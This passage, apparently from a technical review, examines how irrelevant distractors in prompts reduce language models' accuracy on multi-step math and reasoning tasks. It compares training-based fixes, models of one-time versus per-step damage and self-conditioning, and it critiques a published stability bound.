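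The path accuracy results fit the proposed mechanism. A solution passes this test only if it uses all the needed quantities and no others. On noisy problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained on clean problems passed 41% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on mixed distractors. Some of the difference may come from solutions that used extra quantities harmlessly, since these also fail. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models' final answers were right.

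Training with light or medium distractors removed most of the loss, but it also lowered accuracy on clean problems by 13 to 15 points. Beyond 15 steps, both models did worse than the clean-trained one, with or without noise. This is hard to explain for the light-distractor model because, by Yang and colleagues' own cutoffs, a "light" problem with eleven or more steps contains no distractors, so both it and the clean-trained model trained on the same kind of long problem. Yet on clean problems of 16 to 22 steps, the light-distractor model scored 7% and the clean-trained model 17%. With 2,100 test problems, that gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions. It could still be due to chance in training, since Yang and colleagues give only one figure for each kind of training and don't show how much it would vary between runs.

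The cutoffs also affect the last column of the table. Beyond 15 steps, "light" test problems have no distractors either, so a third of the problems counted as noisy are clean. On the "hard" problems alone, the hard-trained model scored 76.3% within the trained lengths and 14.6% beyond them. Relative to its accuracy on clean problems, this was a drop of 7% on the shorter problems and 27% on the longer ones. Its learned ability to ignore distractors therefore carried over only partly to longer problems, but length itself reduced accuracy far more, from 82% to 20% on clean problems.

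The benefit of mixed training disappeared even faster. On noisy problems, the model trained on mixed distractors led the clean-trained one by 37 points at up to 15 steps, by 11 points at 16 steps, and by at most 4 points from 17 steps on. In an earlier run, Yang and colleagues trained on problems of two to seven steps, and accuracy again dropped sharply on longer problems.

Yang and colleagues also compared two training methods. Full fine-tuning, which they call continued pretraining, adjusts every parameter, while LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. Full fine-tuning did much better when the training data was clean and somewhat better when it included distractors. They conclude that full fine-tuning makes a model more robust even without distractors in the data. This is true compared with LoRA, but the clean-trained model in the table was fully fine-tuned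 and still lost more than half of its correct solutions.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tried to improve the trained models' answers with a search. A second model, called a process reward model, scored each partial solution. They had trained it on solutions in which a program found the first mistake and labelled the steps before it as good and every step from it onward as bad. The main model proposed several versions of each next step, and the search continued only from those with the highest scores.

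On noisy problems of 16 to 22 steps, the search nearly doubled the medium-trained model's step accuracy, from 7.2% to 13.5%. This is the "up to 6.29%" improvement in the paper's summary, measured in percentage points. The hard-trained model gained 5.6 points and reached 24.2%, the best result at those lengths. On shorter problems, the search added only 0.5 to 4.3 points, and it left the clean-trained model at 36.4%. The search, which chooses among a model's proposed steps, did not make up for training without distractors.

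### ProbleMathic

GSM-DC's sentences all follow templates, so a model might learn to ignore distractors there without being able to do so in ordinary prose. Anantheswaran and colleagues' dataset, ProbleMathic, uses more natural word problems. Its simple problems need one operation and its complex ones need more. In one simple problem, a drawer holds 11 rulers, someone adds 14 more, and the task is to find the total. The distractor is that the drawer goes from 80% to 95% full.

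Anantheswaran and colleagues report that nine models lost about 26% of their correct answers on average, although the nine losses they list average 29%. Three of the models are almost the same size:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 86.6% | 70.7% | 15.9 points | 18% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.1% | 25.6% | 11.5 points | 31% |
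| Qwen 1.5 72B | 73.4% | 42.9% | 30.5 points | 42% |

Qwen lost about twice as much as Llama 3 by either measure. A difference of two billion parameters can't plausibly explain that, which leaves differences in training or architecture.

The size of the losses is less certain than the ranking. The paper lists 60 simple and 73 complex test problems, but most of its scores only fit test sets of 80 clean and 61 noisy simple problems, and 108 clean and 109 noisy complex ones. The clean and noisy sets therefore can't match problem for problem, and part of the loss may be because one set is harder than the other.

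Anantheswaran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on either clean or noisy problems. Averaged over the three models, noise lowered accuracy on simple problems by 10.1 points after clean training and by 2.6 points after noisy training. On complex problems, noise lowered accuracy by 4.5 points after clean training, but after noisy training the models scored 0.8 points higher with noise than without it.

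They report an 8% improvement on noisy problems, based on average gains of 8.19 points on simple problems and 7.07 on complex ones. The 8.19 figure matches their results only if Llama 2 13B's gain is taken from training on clean and noisy problems together. With noisy training alone, that model answered one fewer of the 61 noisy simple problems correctly, and the average gain was 7.1 points. With so few problems, the results for single models are very uncertain, but all three models gained 7 to 14 points on noisy versions of problems from another dataset, MultiArith.

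The simple account doesn't explain why training on clean and noisy problems together left most of the loss in place (8.1 points on simple problems and 3.5 on complex ones), although the models saw all of the same distractors. In GSM-DC, a similar mixture worked almost as well as noisy problems alone. The difference may come from ProbleMathic's solutions, which GPT-4 wrote. For noisy problems, they explain which numbers are irrelevant before working out the answer. Noisy training therefore exposed the models to distractors and also taught them a procedure for identifying irrelevant numbers, which adding clean problems may have diluted.

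### Does reasoning training help at the same size?

Developers also change a model's training when they turn it into a reasoning model. For example, the reasoning model o1-preview lost an average of 2.7 points in Chatziveroglou and colleagues' tests while GPT-4o lost 16.1, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, compared an ordinary and a reasoning-trained version of the open model Olmo 3, both with 7 billion parameters. They tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, after adding either passages from Shakespeare's plays or an earlier conversation about unrelated problems:

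| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Clean accuracy | With Shakespeare | After unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning-trained | 95.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% |

The reasoning-trained version lost slightly more in both tests but still scored higher. The losses differ by at most 2.3 points, which could be chance. At least in this pair, reasoning training improved accuracy but didn't reduce the model's losses to noise. The logic problems don't show a uniform benefit either, since the lowest score Islam and colleagues recorded with distractors came from a reasoning-trained model.

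Rodionov and colleagues also tested five reasoning models released in 2025 and 2026 on olympiad math problems and graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Clean accuracy, math | Loss with Shakespeare, math | Clean accuracy, science | Loss with Shakespeare, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 2.5 points | 89.6% | 0.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 4.0 points | 81.6% | 3.6 points |
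| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 5.7 points | 84.1% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 6.7 points | 85.1% | 3.0 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8% | 9.8 points | 78.3% | 20.7 points |

Reasoning training does not remove the problem, and total size does not predict which models lose the most. GPT-OSS 120B has about four times as many total parameters as Gemma 4 31B, though far fewer active ones, and it lost more on both tests. It lost only 2.3 points in English when Xu and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to grade-school problems, so its resistance to a short distractor did not extend to long passages placed before much harder questions.

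In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that seven reasoning models scored lower across eleven benchmarks when the input included a random document, a random chat history or a distractor written to look relevant. On AIME competition problems, Qwen3 4B Thinking fell from 82.7% to about 60% with each type of noise, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to between 81% and 83%.

The most dramatic reported drop, 81% for a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, depends on using the harmonic mean of eleven benchmark scores, which the lowest scores dominate. This model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a drop of 45%.

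### When training on noise fails

If missing distractors cause the loss, developers should be able to fix a reasoning model by adding them to its training data. Lee and colleagues tried this with three open models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, lowered noisy scores in eight of nine combinations of model and noise. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, did better. With distractors written to look relevant, Qwen3 4B's average score across the eleven benchmarks changed as follows:

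| Training on noisy data | Average noisy score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, also rewarding use of the right source | 33.4 |

To earn the extra reward in the last row, a model had to copy or paraphrase the useful part of the prompt into a marked section of its reasoning. A separate model judged whether it had picked the right part.

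Lee and colleagues blame the failure of supervised fine-tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. Their result conflicts less with GSM-DC and ProbleMathic than it seems to, because those studies mostly tested models on the kind of problem they had been trained on, while Lee and colleagues used benchmarks quite unlike the training data. Learning to ignore distractors in one kind of problem evidently doesn't guarantee better performance on noisy prompts in general.

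Rodionov and colleagues had more success with supervised training, but mainly in preventing irrelevant text in the prompt from shortening the model's reasoning. They took an early reasoning-trained version of Olmo 3 7B and trained it further on examples with Shakespeare or unrelated conversations added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its reasoning on MATH-500 by 29%, and afterward by only 2%. The effect on accuracy was limited. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 96.1% without added text, from 91.4% to 93.8% with the Shakespeare text, and from 89.1% to 89.8% with an unrelated conversation of the same length. The accuracy loss from added text therefore shrank from 3.1 to 2.3 points for Shakespeare but grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points for the conversation.

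*Less Noise, More Voice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more targeted method. When a model rarely solves a problem, the method deletes the few words in the prompt that interfere most. The model then attempts the shortened problem, and its correct solutions help train it on the original wording. This raised math scores by an average of 3.88% over a standard form of reinforcement learning. The result suggests that ordinary problems already contain words that act as noise for a particular model.

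Training on tidy word problems can't be the whole cause, though, because irrelevant text also affects tasks without numbers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score a model gave to "Berlin" as the next word. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Stopping about ten of them in each model, about 1% of the total, from reading the irrelevant text recovered on average 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tasks, with no retraining and no change in size.

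### The reply from the side of scale

Someone who thinks size matters more can accept that training helps and argue that it helps larger models more. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger classifiers did gain more from training when all the models saw the same number of attacks, but not when they used the same amount of computation. The reasoning experiments don't show a clear pattern. On ProbleMathic's noisy complex problems, noisy training improved Llama 2 13B by 10.1 points and Llama 2 7B by 6.4. On the noisy simple problems, the 13B model lost 1.6 points and the 7B model gained 8.2.

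In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the best form of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 4B's average scores on noisy inputs by 6 to 9 points and Qwen3 30B's by 1 to 3. (The paper prints one of Qwen3 4B's averages as 55.5, but the eleven benchmark results behind it average 44.7, which is the figure used here.) Qwen3 30B started from higher scores, so it had less to gain. It is also a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, which makes it the smaller of the two by active parameters.

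Better evidence for size comes from models with very similar training. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports an experiment on the Llama 2 family, with prompts containing 16 worked examples and increasing amounts of distracting information. On ProbleMathic's complex problems, only the 7-billion-parameter model clearly lost accuracy as the noise increased, while the larger models stayed more stable. On simple problems, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models both got noticeably worse. The paper attributes the difference to larger models being better at separating relevant quantities from distractors when the solution is complicated.

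A model may also need a certain number of layers before it can learn to be selective. Ye and colleagues found that a 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer one with about twice as many parameters. They attribute this to the planning a model must do internally before it writes, when it traces which quantities the answer depends on. A shallow network might therefore fail to learn this planning from any amount of suitable data. So capacity matters, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of it.

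The most serious difficulty is that larger commercial models usually get more training too. A developer's largest model may get more data, more reinforcement learning and more careful checking. Either size or training could therefore explain why Mistral Large handles a wrong calculation better than Ministral 3B. Comparisons that favor training have a similar problem, since GPT-4o and o1-preview may also differ in size.

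Separating the effect of training from that of size would require training small and large models of the same design, each with and without distractors, and testing all of them on clean and noisy problems. Yang and colleagues did this only for small models. Their 1-billion-parameter model lost 46 points after training on clean problems, but nobody knows how much a 70-billion-parameter model would lose after the same training.

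## Does noise do its damage once or at every step?

A distractor could harm a solution once, when the model reads the problem and chooses what to calculate, or it could raise the chance of a mistake at every step. Chatziveroglou and colleagues suggested that the accuracy loss depends on how a model filters its input, which would affect short and long problems about equally. Yang and colleagues found losses that grew with the number of steps. Each possibility can be written as a simple model that predicts accuracy.

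### One-time and per-step damage

Let *p* be the chance that a model gets each step right without noise, and *n* the number of steps. If the answer is right only when every step is right, and steps succeed or fail independently, clean accuracy is *p*^*n*.

Under one-time damage, noise makes the model misread the problem with probability *q*, and the steps then go as usual:

noisy accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *p*^*n*

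Relative loss is then *q* at every length. Absolute loss is *q* × *p*^*n*, which shrinks as problems get longer, because the model would have failed more of the long ones even without noise.

Under per-step damage, noise lowers the chance of getting each step right from *p* to *r*:

noisy accuracy = *r*^*n*

Relative loss is 1 − (*r*/*p*)^*n*, which keeps growing with length. Absolute loss rises at first, then falls once the model fails most long problems even without noise. With *p* = 0.98, *q* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.95, the two models give:

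| Steps | Clean accuracy | One-time: absolute loss | One-time: relative loss | Per-step: absolute loss | Per-step: relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 9.6 points | 10% | 5.8 points | 6% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 9.0 points | 10% | 13.0 points | 14% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 8.2 points | 10% | 21.8 points | 27% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 6.7 points | 10% | 30.9 points | 46% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 3.6 points | 10% | 28.7 points | 79% |

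The per-step loss peaks at about 30 steps, where it reaches 33 points. At three and four steps, the two models predict nearly the same loss (9.4 and 8.4 points at three, 9.2 and 10.8 at four). Half of the GSM8K test problems have three or four steps, so GSM8K is a poor benchmark for telling the models apart.

Noise could also do both kinds of damage, which would make noisy accuracy (1 − *q*) × *r*^*n*. Dividing by clean accuracy and taking logarithms gives

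ln(noisy / clean) = ln(1 − *q*) + *n* × ln(*r*/*p*)

This is a straight line in *n*. Its slope measures the damage per step, and its intercept (the value at zero steps) measures the one-time damage. In the example above, one-time damage gives a flat line at −0.105, and per-step damage gives a line that starts at zero and drops by 0.031 with each step.

The test requires clean and noisy accuracy at several solution lengths, with the same amount of noise at each. It also requires many problems, because the two example lines are only 0.21 apart at ten steps. With 100 clean and 100 noisy problems, the margin of error on the per-step figure is about 0.19, almost as large as that gap.

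### Applying the test to published accuracies

The roughly constant losses in Chatziveroglou and colleagues' experiment suggest one-time damage, but mild per-step damage could produce much the same pattern. Stray instructions lowered scores by 8.5 points on average, on problems that averaged about four steps. If *p* is 0.98, per-step damage produces that average when *r* is about 0.956. The loss then grows from 5 points at two steps to 14 at seven. This 9-point rise is within the five to ten points of variation that Chatziveroglou and colleagues treat as roughly constant.

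Other studies lack data that the test needs. Islam and colleagues added distractors only to chains of four rules, except in prompts that also contained a contradiction, so their results don't show how the effect of distractors alone changes with chain length. Shi and colleagues reported scores by number of steps for noisy prompts but not for clean ones. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require linking several facts, the amount of noise grows with the number of links, because a four-link question comes with four chains of distractors. GPT-4o's F1 score, which gives partial credit, fell from 52.8 on two-link questions to 36.5 on four-link ones. That fall could equally come from per-step damage or from one-time damage that increases with the amount of noise.

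Zhou tested models at many lengths, with and without noise, but gives the accuracy at each length only as plotted curves. The printed score is the area under the curve. For Qwen2.5-72B, this area falls from 2,187 without noise to 927 when distractors extend the problem to about 8,000 tokens. One-time damage fits this drop if *q* is 0.58, and per-step damage fits it if the chance of getting a step right falls from about 0.96 to 0.91. Noisy accuracy on two-step problems would be about 39% with one-time damage and 83% with per-step damage, but the area alone can't separate the two explanations.

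Yang and colleagues' training experiment allows a rough version of the test, with two points per line. The shorter problems have 2 to 15 steps (8.5 on average), and the longer ones have 16 to 22 (19 on average).

| Model and test noise | Up to 15 steps: noisy / clean | Logarithm | 16 to 22 steps: noisy / clean | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, all noise levels | 0.44 | −0.83 | 0.77 | −0.26 |
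| Hard-trained, all noise levels | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Hard-trained, hard noise only | 0.93 | −0.08 | 0.73 | −0.31 |

One of the three lines rises, one stays flat and one falls. Neither model of damage can produce the rising line, and with thousands of problems, chance can't explain it either. Part of the rise occurs because longer problems contain less noise. The program that writes the problems limits the total size of each graph, so a longer solution leaves less room for distractors, and a third of the longer "noisy" problems have none. If the clean-trained model solved the problems without distractors at its usual clean rate, its ratio on the rest is 0.66, still well above 0.44.

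The comparison that uses only hard noise is less affected by this problem, and it suggests that noise does damage at every step. Its slope is about −0.022 per step, so noise lowers the chance of getting each step right by about 2%. Its intercept is 0.11 with a margin of error of 0.17, so there is no sign of one-time damage. But the slope is only just distinguishable from zero, and some of the problems are longer than any in the model's training data. Averaging over many lengths also gives extra weight to the shortest problems in each range, which the model solves most often.

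Grok-3-Beta's accuracy falls too steeply for noise to do the same proportional damage at every step. On five-step problems, its step accuracy fell from 43% to 19% when the number of distractors rose from one to fifteen, a change of −0.82 in the natural logarithm. The published exponent implies that its accuracy on two-step problems fell from about 80% to 73%, a change of −0.09. If so, constant damage per step would produce a change of only −0.23 at five steps.

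The S-shaped decline that Zhou found without noise could explain this. If clean accuracy were *p*^*n*, its logarithm would fall in a straight line from the first step, but an S-curve stays high before it drops. On the example curve used earlier, where noise always has the effect of two extra steps, the logarithm of noisy over clean accuracy is −0.03 at two steps, −0.62 at ten and −0.99 at eighteen. It falls faster and faster, then levels off near −1. A researcher who tested only short problems would see growing per-step damage, while one who tested only very long problems would see a nearly flat line, which would suggest one-time damage. The test is therefore reliable only where clean accuracy follows *p*^*n*.

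### What kind of mistake noise causes

The type of mistake can also help show when noise did its damage. A model that gives no answer, as often happened with long irrelevant documents, has usually lost track of the question before taking any step. An arithmetic error with the right numbers happens during a step. A wrong number is ambiguous, because the model may have chosen it while planning or introduced it later.

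Least-to-most prompting shows whether noise corrupted the plan or a later step, because the model writes down its plan first. Shi and colleagues give examples of both. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and wants enough for a year, which costs $48. The distractor is that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months. The model's plan is wrong from its first question, which is how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, and the model arrives at $960.

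In another problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and her mother's monthly rent is $10. The model makes a correct plan that doesn't mention the rent, but then subtracts the rent in the last calculation and answers $66 instead of $76. So the same prompting method can fail at either point.

A distractor can also cause an error when the model never uses it in a calculation. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model repeated the sentence about the shampoo, ignored the 10, and multiplied $8 by 12 months as if a bar lasted only one month.

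On noisy problems of up to 15 steps, Yang and colleagues' clean-trained model used exactly the right quantities in 41.3% of its solutions, and in 35.9% it also got every calculation right. Arithmetic errors alone therefore spoiled 5.4% of the solutions. Noise lowered this model's score by 46 points, so these errors can explain at most about an eighth of the loss. The choice of quantities clearly mattered more, though Yang and colleagues may be right to conclude that noise disrupts arithmetic too.

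Problems of 17 to 22 steps provide a stronger test, because calculation errors should be more common there if noise made arithmetic less reliable at every step. The two scores are identical at each of these lengths, so none of the roughly 210 solutions with the right quantities contained a wrong calculation.

It is harder to establish when a model chooses the wrong quantities. In the small model that Ye and colleagues trained, the internal state had usually marked an unneeded quantity as needed before the model began writing, which suggests that the mistake happens early. Lee and colleagues found signs of trouble later. Reasoning models wrote more and scored lower when a distractor resembled the question more closely, but longer distractors didn't make them write more. Lee and colleagues infer that the models keep reviewing similar-looking distractors while solving the problem.

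One wrong choice can also affect the steps that follow. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes this in systems that answer chemistry questions by searching for documents several times. Sometimes a search picks up a similar but irrelevant group of compounds, and later searches stay on that group, which the paper calls a "distractor latch". Accuracy was 84.8% without a latch and 30.9% with one. Part of that gap may be because harder questions cause more latches. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) similarly found that irrelevant steps early in a model's reasoning were associated with more wrong answers than irrelevant steps at the end.

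A latch is a single event, but each step may bring a new chance of one. If that chance is constant, accuracy falls exactly as it does under per-step damage. The logarithm test therefore can't distinguish noise that slightly disturbs every calculation from noise that completely ruins one choice, if longer problems contain more such choices.

### Do steps fail independently?

Both models of damage assume that a step's chance of success doesn't depend on its position or on what happened before it. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) derives a similar rule from a testable property. If a prompt joins two unrelated questions, the chance of getting both right should be the product of the separate accuracies. A model that solves 90% of one kind of question and 80% of another should get both right 72% of the time.

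Recent models don't seem to have a constant success rate per step. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports accuracy on questions that need two to five linked look-ups. Without added noise, five models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, together got 84% of four-link questions right. A constant success rate per link would give 81% on five-link questions, but they got 66%. However, the models all answered the same few questions, and the individual links in longer questions may be harder.

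Dependence between steps doesn't necessarily make long solutions less reliable. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that independence gives an upper limit on success, because an error at one step can make the next step harder. But if each step's overall failure rate is fixed, this kind of dependence raises the chance that every step succeeds. Suppose that each of two steps fails 10% of the time. Both steps succeed 81% of the time if the failures are independent, and 90% of the time if they always coincide. When a solution needs every step to be right, the first error already ruins it, so further errors do no more harm.

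In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that every token in an output carries the same risk of error. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as those in factual claims and logical connections, and many easy ones. With a 1% error rate on every token, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time. If only nine tokens carry that risk and the rest are safe, this rises to 91%. By the same reasoning, noise that raised the error rate on those nine tokens to 5% would lower accuracy to 63%, however many easy tokens surrounded them. The number of key tokens would then predict the drop in accuracy better than the number of steps. Nobody has measured error rates and the number of key tokens on the same benchmark, so this remains a proposal.

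Errors may also become more likely as a solution goes on. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proposes a formula in which earlier errors raise the failure rate at step *t* to *q̄*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q̄* is the rate at the first step and *c* is the influence of earlier errors. With *q̄* at 2% and *c* at 0.1, the rate is 4.7% at step 10 and 12% at step 20. The paper doesn't estimate *q̄* or *c* from data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes rising error to position, as the model's attention to its earlier work weakens. But it estimates the rise from overall accuracy, which can't separate the effect of position from that of earlier mistakes.

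### How mistakes spread

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that does separate them. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and almost every model got the first turn right. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

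The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. As the share of errors in the history grew, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) had already reported that the extra errors a model makes because it relies on its own output grow almost in proportion to length.

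Self-conditioning can make one-time damage look like per-step damage. If noise causes a single early mistake, that mistake stays in the text and makes later steps less reliable. Counting errors at each step would then show more of them throughout the solution.

Reasoning-trained versions of Qwen3 didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model toward solving the task rather than continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may have treated each turn afresh because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the prompt. For models without reasoning training, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

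This seems to conflict with Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that large models recover well from a wrong calculation. But they gave their models a worked solution with only one wrong calculation and let them write out their own working. In the main self-conditioning tests, the models had to answer immediately, after a history that could contain dozens of errors. So a large model may be able to correct an isolated mistake and still copy a pattern of mistakes.

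Self-correction should protect against per-step damage more than against misreading. Suppose noise raises the error rate per step from 2% to 5%, and the model catches and fixes 80% of its errors. The error rates then fall to 0.4% and 1%, and the accuracy lost to noise on a 20-step problem shrinks from 31 points to about 10. Checking each calculation doesn't help a model that has misread the problem, because every later step can be consistent with the misreading.

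A fresh attempt can fix either kind of damage. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions to each noisy problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems. A model with a 25% chance of success per attempt would do as well, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But it does mean that the distractor made the model misread hardly any of the problems in all 20 attempts.

The strongest models make so few errors per step that grade-school problems are too short to show whether noise does damage at every step. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the dictionary in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If each addition counts as a step, that is about one error in 10,000 steps, although a model could add many of the numbers in parallel. Noise that doubled this error rate would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points on a five-step problem and by 16 points on one with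 2,176 steps.

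## Do longer written solutions absorb noise or amplify it?

A model adding thousands of numbers can write out every partial total or only the answer, so the number of written steps can vary while the number of required steps stays the same. Writing more could give the model more chances to notice that a number is irrelevant, or more chances to use it by mistake. Wang and colleagues conclude from a mathematical argument that longer solutions reduce the effect of noise, but Lee and colleagues found that longer answers were less accurate when the prompt contained distractors.

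### Cutting the written steps

Models do need some written working. Tang, Ou and colleagues gave two models rewritten GSM8K problems with and without the request "Please only provide the final answer" (*Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, 2025). The request lowered Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 94.7% to 38.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 95.0% to 46.3%. Both models still solved about 70% of two-step problems, but their accuracy dropped sharply from three steps on. Llama sometimes worked through the problem despite the request. When Tang and colleagues forced an immediate answer, both models solved fewer than 10% of six-step problems.

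The request is itself a kind of input noise, and it clearly does more damage when a problem requires more steps. But it does so by removing the written working, so it can't show whether writing more steps than necessary protects a model against a distractor.

Beyond that minimum, a solution's length is a poor guide to how much work the problem needs. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports that a model often wrote very long reasoning for problems that should take almost no computation, and in many cases never reached a solution.

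### A bound on how far noise can move the answer

Wang and colleagues treat a solution as a repeated calculation. They represent the prompt *x* and the model's internal state *h* as lists of numbers. Each step combines the previous state with the prompt to produce a new state:

*h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *x*), starting from *h*₀ = 0

They assume that *f* is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in its inputs can change its output only by a limited amount:

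‖*f*(*h*, *x*) − *f*(*h*′, *x*′)‖ ≤ *γ*‖*h* − *h*′‖ + *C*‖*x* − *x*′‖

The double bars stand for distance. The constant *γ* (gamma) limits how much of a difference in the previous state carries over into the next one. *C* limits how much a difference in the prompt adds at every step.

Now compare a clean prompt with a noisy one. Let *e*_K be the distance between the two states after *K* steps, divided by the distance between the two prompts. The assumption gives *e*_K ≤ *γe*_(K−1) + *C*, and applying this *K* times gives

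*e*_K ≤ *γ*^*K* × *e*₀ + *C*(1 + *γ* + … + *γ*^(*K*−1))

The sum in brackets equals (1 − *γ*^*K*)/(1 − *γ*). The published bound has the same form, with *A* in place of *e*₀:

*e*_K ≤ *Aγ*^*K* + *C*(1 − *γ*^*K*)/(1 − *γ*)

Here *A* is the largest movement the noise can cause in the first step. Wang and colleagues assume that *γ* is below 1 and conclude that the bound falls as *K* grows, and that more steps therefore reduce the effect of noise.

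The first term does shrink with *K*, but the second one grows. Rearranging shows which of them wins:

*e*_K ≤ *C*/(1 − *γ*) + (*A* − *C*/(1 − *γ*)) × *γ*^*K*

The bound falls with more steps only if *A* is greater than *C*/(1 − *γ*). This can't happen, because both solutions start from the same state, *h*₀ = 0, so only the difference between the prompts can separate them in the first step. That makes *A* at most *C*, which is never greater than *C*/(1 − *γ*). With *A* = *C* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, and it keeps rising toward 2. The amount of noise that the model can provably tolerate therefore shrinks with more steps, rather than growing as stated in the paper's abstract.

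The published proof also contains a small error. It replaces *e*₀, which is zero, with *A*, the movement after the first step, without lowering the exponent to match, so the formula allows a movement of 1.5 after one step when *A* limits it to 1. The corrected bound is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 after one, two and three steps, so each of the formula's values applies one step later.

A rising upper bound doesn't by itself prove that noise does more harm in longer solutions, because the actual movement can be smaller, but some models do reach the bound. If each new state is half the old state plus the prompt, noise of size 1 in the prompt moves the state by 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. So the assumptions don't guarantee that more steps help, though they do guarantee that the effect of noise stays bounded however long the solution gets. The example also shows that the effect need not vanish, which is Wang and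 colleagues' other conclusion.

The paper's main conclusion could hold with a different starting point. Suppose the model first reads the prompt into a state that is very sensitive to noise, so that *A* is 3 while *C* and *γ* stay the same. The formula then gives 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, so longer solutions repair part of the early damage. This would describe a model that misreads a noisy problem and gradually recovers, but it isn't the model in the paper.

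Even then, a falling bound would have a drawback, because the inequality covers every change to the prompt, including those that change the correct answer. If extra steps shrank the effect of all changes toward zero, the model would give the same answer whether Claire eats three eggs a day or four. Absorbing noise means ignoring irrelevant changes while still responding to relevant ones, and two constants can't represent that difference.

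The ceiling also requires *γ* to be below 1. With *γ* = 1.1 and *C* = 1, the corrected bound reaches 16 after ten steps and 57 after twenty. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) uses a similar recursion but adds new random error at every step. The errors grow exponentially if each step amplifies them. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) finds that the amplification can in principle grow exponentially with the number of steps, but argues that it decays in trained transformers, the networks behind language models. Even so, the loss in its experiments on graph problems increased significantly with the number of steps. The mathematics allows both absorption and amplification, so measurements are needed to tell which happens.

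### Answers that change with the wording

In experiments that don't depend on their proof, Wang and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition math (MATH), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They varied the wording of the instructions as the noise. Each model answered every question under 11 to 29 different prompts, taken from three automatic methods for improving prompts.

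They measured how much the answers varied. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the *M* prompts leads to answer *i*, then

fluctuation = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *M*

Normalized entropy is 0 if all the prompts lead to the same answer and 1 if they all lead to different ones. With 16 prompts split evenly between two answers, it is 0.25.

| Model | Accuracy, MATH | Fluctuation, MATH | Fluctuation, MMLU-Pro | Fluctuation, GPQA | Fitted *γ*, MATH |
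|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 0.622 | 0.509 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 0.350 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from R1 | 64.8% | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.371 | 0.879 |
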